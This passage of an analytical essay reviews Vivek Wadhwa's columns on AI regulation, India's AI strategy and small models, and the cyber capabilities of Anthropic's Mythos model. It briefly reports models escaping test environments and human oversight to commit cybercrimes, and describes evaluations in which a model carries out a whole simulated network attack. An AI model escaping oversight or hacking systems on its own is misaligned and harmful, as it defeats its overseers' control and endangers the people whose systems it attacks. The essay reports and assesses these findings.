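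India adopted parts of such a programme, though there is no evidence that Wadhwa and Gupta influenced it. The government launched its IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with plans for seven areas. By February 2025 it had concentrated on computing and, to some extent, on models for Indian languages, and had neglected data, talent and research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Silicon Valley remained dominant. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the United States and China together controlled about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. That month OpenAI (2026), the company Wadhwa and Gupta wanted India to displace, announced a partnership with the Tata Group to build "sovereign AI capabilities" in India. ChatGPT already had more than 100 million weekly users there, and Altman now described the country as well placed to shape AI's future (Padmanabhan, 2026).

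### Founders with better priorities

In two later Dialogue columns, Wadhwa relies more on the judgement of entrepreneurs than on the state. The order of his columns there suggests that one dates from mid-2024 and the other from early 2025.

Dialogue Review's *Beware the Valley's fake utopia* explains what he meant by executives who are out of touch. He had told 91 visiting Indian students to learn from Silicon Valley's "tech bros" without becoming like them. He argued that people who live among manicured lawns and ski slopes see few serious problems, so they spend billions on "silly apps". Indian founders, he believed, would choose better problems because they see poverty and disease firsthand. He also praised the Valley's habit of sharing knowledge. The column doesn't mention AI, and his explanation is incomplete because a founder in Mumbai who depends on the same investors would face the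 same pressure to chase profit, regardless of surroundings.

In *India's great trilemma*, published in Dialogue Review, Wadhwa applied the three questions from *The Driver in the Driverless Car* to self-driving cars, drones, cashless payment and AI diagnosis. The questions ask whether a technology benefits everyone equally, what its risks are and how it affects autonomy. Diagnostic AI could reach remote villages but might be biased. Wadhwa disclosed that he was developing AI diagnostics at Vionix. Cashless payment could exclude older people who distrust it. He concluded that none of the risks should hold India back, and he proposed no rules to address them.

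### The case for waiting

The economist Tyler Cowen thought in autumn 2023 that the United States should not yet regulate AI as such. *New laws to regulate AI would be premature* summarised what he had told a Senate forum. He said that laws against fraud and violence already covered AI, and that the agencies overseeing medicine or legal services could update their own rules. He opposed requiring developers to prove a model harmless to get a licence, because nobody could foresee all the uses of such a general technology and some harm would be the user's fault. He also thought that officials had little expertise in AI and that market experiments would teach everyone more. He would consider broader rules once the industry had settled and its risks were better known.

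Cowen's approach is a reasonable response to half of the Collingridge dilemma, and it is better argued than Wadhwa's one sentence. It takes less account of the other half. By the time an industry settles, its largest companies may be powerful enough to shape the rules, as Wadhwa and Gupta feared. The approach also works best when AI does something an agency already oversees. A medical regulator can deal with bad advice about a drug, but it has no role when a model breaks out of a company's test environment.

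Such incidents had become a political issue by 2026. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter to the US Senate (ARI, 2026). They cited models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Wadhwa and Gupta had said much the same three years earlier, but the coalition drew a different conclusion, asking for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits of the existing companies.

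### The laws of 2026

The European Union now has the sort of tight regulation that Wadhwa asked for in 2022. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research prevents the Commission from using these powers on models that are still in testing.

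The United States had only proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three that were before Congress on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which is the licensing that Cowen opposed. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. It comes closest to Wadhwa's view in 2017, when he told Carnegie Council that manufacturers should be responsible for the harm their products do.

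Wadhwa's warning about lobbying has proved partly right. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent. If he is right, a leading company tried to shape the law to suit itself. But Wadhwa had predicted lobbying for rules so expensive that start-ups could not afford to comply, whereas Hashim criticised this draft for being too weak.

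### Whether more developers would mean more accountability

The European and American approaches depend on AI development being concentrated in a few companies. A regulator can evaluate those companies' models, fine the companies, or keep a model off the market, because it knows where to find them. Wadhwa and Gupta wanted many more developers, working from a model that anyone could download. Suppose an Indian institute released such a model, a start-up in Kenya adapted it for diagnosis, and a clinic using it misdiagnosed a patient. Each could blame another, and the institute could not recall the copies. Criminals could also download the model. Wadhwa and Gupta thought shared technology would help the "brightest minds" counter them, but gave no reason to expect the defenders to stay ahead.

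Wider development could also help accountability. Independent researchers could test an open model without its maker's permission. A government would find it easier to block a company's product if hospitals and schools had a public alternative. A public developer would need independent oversight, though, since a state that both builds and regulates a model has a reason to overlook the model's faults.

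The plan's training cloud could make control easier, because its operator would know who was training large models and could require safety tests in return for computing time. Telescope committees already choose among applicants in a similar way. Wadhwa and Gupta did not suggest such conditions, and they rejected limits on sharing finished models, saying these "would only cripple innovation".

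## 2024 to 2026: small models, India's choices and AI hacking

In September 2024, a year after attacking Silicon Valley's leaders, Wadhwa was hopeful about almost everything AI might do. In *The future is charging at us*, he called the recent leaps in generative AI "just the warm-up" (Wadhwa, 2024). He expected air taxis to become as common as yellow cabs and household robots as common as dishwashers, and thought AI might soon diagnose disease better than human doctors. He worried about privacy, jobs and a future in which only the wealthy could afford the best medicine, but he didn't suggest that AI might stop improving.

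Less than six weeks later he told investors that LLMs "may have already peaked". Both columns could be right, because most of his September examples depended on robots, gene editing or cheap energy rather than chatbots. But in the second column he began to argue, as he did until the end of 2025, that companies were wasting money on ever larger models and that others, especially in India, could do better with less.

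### The case against larger models

Wadhwa (2024), in *The next wave of AI won't be driven by LLMs*, argued that an LLM predicts text without understanding it, so it hallucinates and can't solve complex problems as a person can. He thought that more data and computing power wouldn't cure this, and that each new version brought a smaller improvement. He placed LLMs near the top of an S-curve, in which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off at its natural limit. He compared the venture capitalists who kept funding LLM start-ups to lemmings.

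S-curves are hard to use for forecasting, though they are easy to recognise afterwards. In the simplest kind, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A technology at 10% of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its initial rate, and at half its ceiling it grows at half its initial rate. To place LLMs near the top, Wadhwa needed a measure of their performance and an estimate of the ceiling, and he gave neither. He relied on a new Apple paper without saying what its experiments found. It was probably *GSM-Symbolic*, which found that models got more school mathematics problems wrong when researchers changed the numbers or added an irrelevant sentence. That showed that the models of 2024 were unreliable at reasoning, but it couldn't show that later ones would be.

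He was more accurate in saying that size alone wouldn't be enough. Developers have since made much of their progress by training models to work through a problem at length before answering. But they applied that training to LLMs, so the next advances still came from the technology he expected to stall.

The alternatives he recommended included neurosymbolic AI, which combines a neural network with explicit logical rules. For example, a network could read a taxpayer's letter and written rules could then calculate the tax, so that an inspector could check each step. He also favoured smaller, more efficient models, which later became his main recommendation.

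A column from eight days earlier helps explain why he thought latecomers could succeed with other people's technology. Geoffrey Hinton had just shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. He had popularised backpropagation, a method of calculating how much each parameter contributed to a network's error so that training can adjust the parameters. Critics said the prize overlooked Paul Werbos and Shun-Ichi Amari, who had done important work in the 1970s. In *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point*, Wadhwa (2024) agreed that the two deserved more credit, but argued that in business, refining an idea and bringing it to a mass market matters more than having it first. He cited Apple's success with the smartphone and Google's with the search engine. His examples are all successes, so they don't show how often this strategy fails.

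### Vionix and specialised AI

Wadhwa's business interest in specialised AI comes from his diagnostics company, Vionix Biosciences. In *Vivek Wadhwa is building the AI-powered anti-Theranos*, Wadhwa (2023) explained the technology and named Theranos, the failed blood-testing start-up, as the example to avoid. The Vionix device turns water into non-thermal plasma, an electrically charged gas, and back again, producing light whose spectrum depends on the substances in a sample of blood, urine or breath. An AI system then has to learn which light patterns go with which disease.

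That training needs tens of thousands of medical samples for each disease marker. Wadhwa thought Indian pathology laboratories could supply them cheaply, with patients' consent, and that he could build early versions in India for $1 million. He also praised the Indian government for not "creating hurdles with regulation", less than a year after asking for tight regulation of AI.

Mint's *Vivek Wadhwa's new venture aims to use breath to detect cancer* (2023) called the company a "long-shot project". Wadhwa described it in grander terms, and by September 2024 he was promising a home device that would give the results of a comprehensive check-up from one breath in under two minutes. In Dialogue's *Kill or cure?*, he imagined the device comparing a village farmer's breath with hundreds of millions of other profiles.

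None of these columns gives an error rate, which matters a great deal when testing healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has a cancer, and the test detects 95% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, then testing 100,000 people would find 95 of the 100 cancers and raise 4,995 false alarms. Only about one positive result in 54 would be correct. Two other Indian products in *Kill or cure?* are better evidence for specialised AI. HD Medical's smart stethoscope was already approved for sale in the United States, and Qure.ai's system sorts emergency patients by their head and neck scans.

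In *Kill or cure?*, Wadhwa declared his interest, and he signed his December 2025 column as Vionix's chief executive. His October 2024 column, which steered investors towards smaller models, didn't mention the company. He has more to gain from that argument than an ordinary columnist, though this doesn't make it wrong.

### India can build models, but should it?

In a January 2025 Hindustan Times column, Wadhwa wrote that Sam Altman and two founders of the Indian technology company Infosys, Nandan Nilekani and N. R. Narayana Murthy, were underestimating India. His main evidence was Project Indus, an LLM that Tech Mahindra developed for less than $5 million and that could handle 40 Indian languages and dialects. Project Indus shows that an Indian company could fill a gap cheaply, but not that it could compete with OpenAI, which is what Altman's remark was about.

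Two months later he gave India different advice. Wadhwa (2025), in *India Must Build on Existing AI Systems*, said the world already had dozens of foundation models and didn't need more. He argued that Indian companies should build products on free ones such as DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, as they had built an IT industry on other countries' microchips and operating systems.

The two columns don't strictly conflict, since a country may be able to train a model and still have better uses for the money. But in January Wadhwa had criticised Nilekani for steering India towards simpler work, such as computing infrastructure and cloud services, and by March he too was steering it away from foundation models. The larger reversal was from his position in 2023, when he and Vinita Gupta wanted India to train a foundation model and build a huge computing centre. He now said that officials who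 discussed data centres and academics who wanted a national LLM were working on "yesterday's problem".

He didn't say why he had changed his mind. Part of the reason may be DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model drove down American technology shares in January 2025. Its low costs supported his January view that a newcomer could build an LLM without a Silicon Valley budget. But anyone could download the model, which also supported his March view that India didn't need to build its own.

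*Fomo is leading techs astray*, published in Dialogue, probably in mid-2025, repeats much of the March column for managers. "Fomo" is the fear of missing out, which Wadhwa thought was driving India to copy China. He called the LLM market saturated and recommended building platforms, systems on which other companies build products, as app developers do on the iPhone. He claimed that Apple and Microsoft "never dirtied their hands with the groundwork", which is odd because both grew rich from operating systems they controlled. He also admired how platforms "locked in users", although lock-in helps sustain the dominance that he and Gupta had wanted to break.

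### The case for Indian models

Naveen Ashish and Jaijit Bhattacharya argued the opposite in Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, a reply to Nilekani. They said new methods had made training affordable. Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute little. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Low-rank adaptation leaves most of an existing model unchanged and trains a small number of additional values. But all three normally start from an already trained model, so they support Wadhwa's advice at least as well.

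Their argument about language is better. India has 22 official languages, and a model learns little about a language that barely appears in its training text. The Wadhwani Foundation's *India’s pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)* says that Indian languages made up 0.01% of the data for Meta's Llama, compared with 25% for Param 1, a small model from a group of Indian universities. Ashish and Bhattacharya also wanted India to keep control of sensitive data. A downloaded model allows this because it runs on the user's own machines, but the user still depends on a foreign company for the next version.

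The foundation opposed spending public money on foundation models, though it praised Param 1 as a base that Indian developers could adapt. The government had already chosen the start-up Sarvam AI to train a model with 70 billion parameters and promised it 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips for six months. That is about 18 million chip-hours, or $36 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Whether this is good value depends on how much better such a model handles Indian languages than an open model given the same extra training text. Neither Outlook Business nor the foundation makes that comparison.

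### "The progress keeps shrinking"

Wadhwa's December 2025 column, also published in News India Times as *Stop hyping Big AI*, went further than his advice to India. He wrote that large models were growing while "the progress keeps shrinking", and that their sentences were "often gibberish". He said sensible companies were moving to small open models, adapted for one job and running on ordinary hardware. He wanted India to fund shared scientific data, partnerships between universities and start-ups, and cheap chips for specialised models, all of which could benefit Vionix.

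The column uses "small models" for two different things. One is a compact language model, which often gets its abilities from a larger one through distillation. The other is a system like Vionix's, which analyzes light spectra and isn't a language model. Success with spectra isn't evidence that a small language model can replace a large one. Companies that get good small models by distilling large ones still need someone to keep building the large ones.

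Wadhwa also objected that nobody can audit an LLM's mistakes, a version of his black-box argument from 2022. He contrasted this with Vionix, where staff can trace every result to the spectrum that produced it. But the spectrum is only the input, and an engineer can save the question put to a chatbot and still not know why it answered as it did. If all the cancer samples came from one hospital, the Vionix system might learn to recognise that hospital's storage methods, and the saved spectrum wouldn't by itself reveal the mistake.

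The claim of shrinking progress didn't hold up for long. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports tests of a large model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos reveals a growing security gap*, summarised a Quanta article which argued that AI had turned from a curiosity into a useful research partner in mathematics and was contributing "incremental advances on open questions".

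Both fields suit AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof or detect whether an attack worked. The results therefore don't show equal progress in medicine. Wadhwa's column also has no figures for progress per dollar, if that is what he meant.

### Was the market saturated?

Wadhwa's own example is evidence against a saturated market. DeepSeek entered late and, by his account, "won the battle" with a smaller and much cheaper model. AI use was also still spreading quickly in 2026. According to Stanford's AI Index for that year, as reported by Goldman, more than half the world's population used generative AI and nearly 90% of organisations had deployed it. Such high figures could mean that few new customers are left, but existing ones can still give AI more work or switch to a better model.

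Wide use doesn't show that AI companies make a profit, so his warning to investors could still prove right. A market can also grow quickly while a few companies take most of the money, leaving little for the "me-too" start-ups he expected to fail.

His advice to build on existing models is the strongest part of his case. The Wadhwani Foundation pointed out that frequent breakthroughs can turn leading models into "also-rans" within months. An Indian company that trains its own model may therefore spend heavily on something that soon falls behind, while one that builds on free models can switch to a better one. The AI Index also found China level with the United States in performance. Two of the free models Wadhwa recommended, DeepSeek and Qwen, are Chinese, though that doesn't mean they match the best paid models. All this supports using free models more than using small ones, and the argument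 depends on companies continuing to give their models away.

### Claude Mythos and the farewell column

In Dialogue's *Beware the magical mundane*, from around the start of 2026, Wadhwa expected AI to grow more powerful, whereas he had earlier written as if its progress were running out. He thought people would meanwhile stop noticing it, as they had with electricity, and asked who would then provide "checks and balances", but didn't answer.

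A few months later he had a specific danger to write about, because Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had announced in April that the unreleased Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave selected companies and software maintainers access so they could fix their systems first.

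In his farewell column in Dialogue, Wadhwa reported the thousands of flaws correctly but exaggerated the model's skill. He wrote that its abilities were "far beyond anything humans can achieve", whereas Anthropic said that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans". He may have meant speed, which he called the greatest menace. He wrote that an attack could now run continuously from start to finish, faster than people could respond.

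Independent tests support part of this. The AI Security Institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The test therefore shows that AI can carry out a whole attack on a weakly defended system by itself, but not that it would succeed before a competent security team stopped it.

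Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound impressive, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) complained that the company hadn't said how often Mythos reported flaws that didn't exist. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave some of the missing figures. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos had reported in open-source software and rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as Mythos had estimated.

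The update also shows a problem Wadhwa didn't mention, that software maintainers couldn't fix flaws as fast as Anthropic reported them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed only 75. Some asked the company to slow down. The security entrepreneur Tal Kollender told Goldman that a tool like Mythos was in a way an "incredibly expensive alarm", because finding a flaw doesn't repair it. But defenders can also benefit. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, a use of AI that the farewell column doesn't mention.

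### WhatsApp, the Pentagon and the power of AI companies

Wadhwa thought India was especially exposed because its businesses and government communicate mostly through WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta. He gave no figures, and he didn't separate the risk of Meta seeing messages from the risk of attackers breaking into phones. WhatsApp limits what Meta can see by encrypting messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. Encryption doesn't help when an attacker breaks into one of those devices, and AI makes that easier whoever owns the app. A year earlier, Wadhwa had told India to build on Llama, another Meta product. Depending on Llama is different, because an Indian company can run it on its own computers, while Meta operates WhatsApp.

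The farewell column ends by discussing the power of a few companies over a technology that governments need. Wadhwa wrote that the Pentagon was "right to worry" about Anthropic, but he didn't say what the dispute was about. According to Goldman, the Defense Department wanted broad access to Anthropic's systems, and talks reportedly failed because the company insisted on limits, including a ban on use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in court. In 2022 Wadhwa and Mauritz Kop had warned about governments using AI for surveillance and lethal weapons. A company's veto over military policy is a reasonable worry, but here Anthropic was trying to prevent uses that Wadhwa himself had feared.

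Silicon Valley's control may also end sooner than he suggested. In its May update, Anthropic said it expected many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos soon. If any of them offers such a model for download, governments and companies outside the United States can use it, and so can criminals. Open models make Wadhwa's advice to India practical, but they could also spread the danger he described in his farewell.

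Wadhwa's account of large models had changed since December, when he described them as wasteful machines that produced gibberish and said specialised systems were making the real breakthroughs. By the spring he was writing that a large model, Mythos, had rewritten "the rules of cyber conflict". Anthropic described Mythos as general-purpose and attributed its success at hacking to its broader skill at coding and reasoning. Wadhwa could still argue that large models are powerful but a poor investment for India, because it can build on free ones. But he now also believed that command of AI gives nations power, and he didn't explain how India would gain that command if it left others to build the most capable models.
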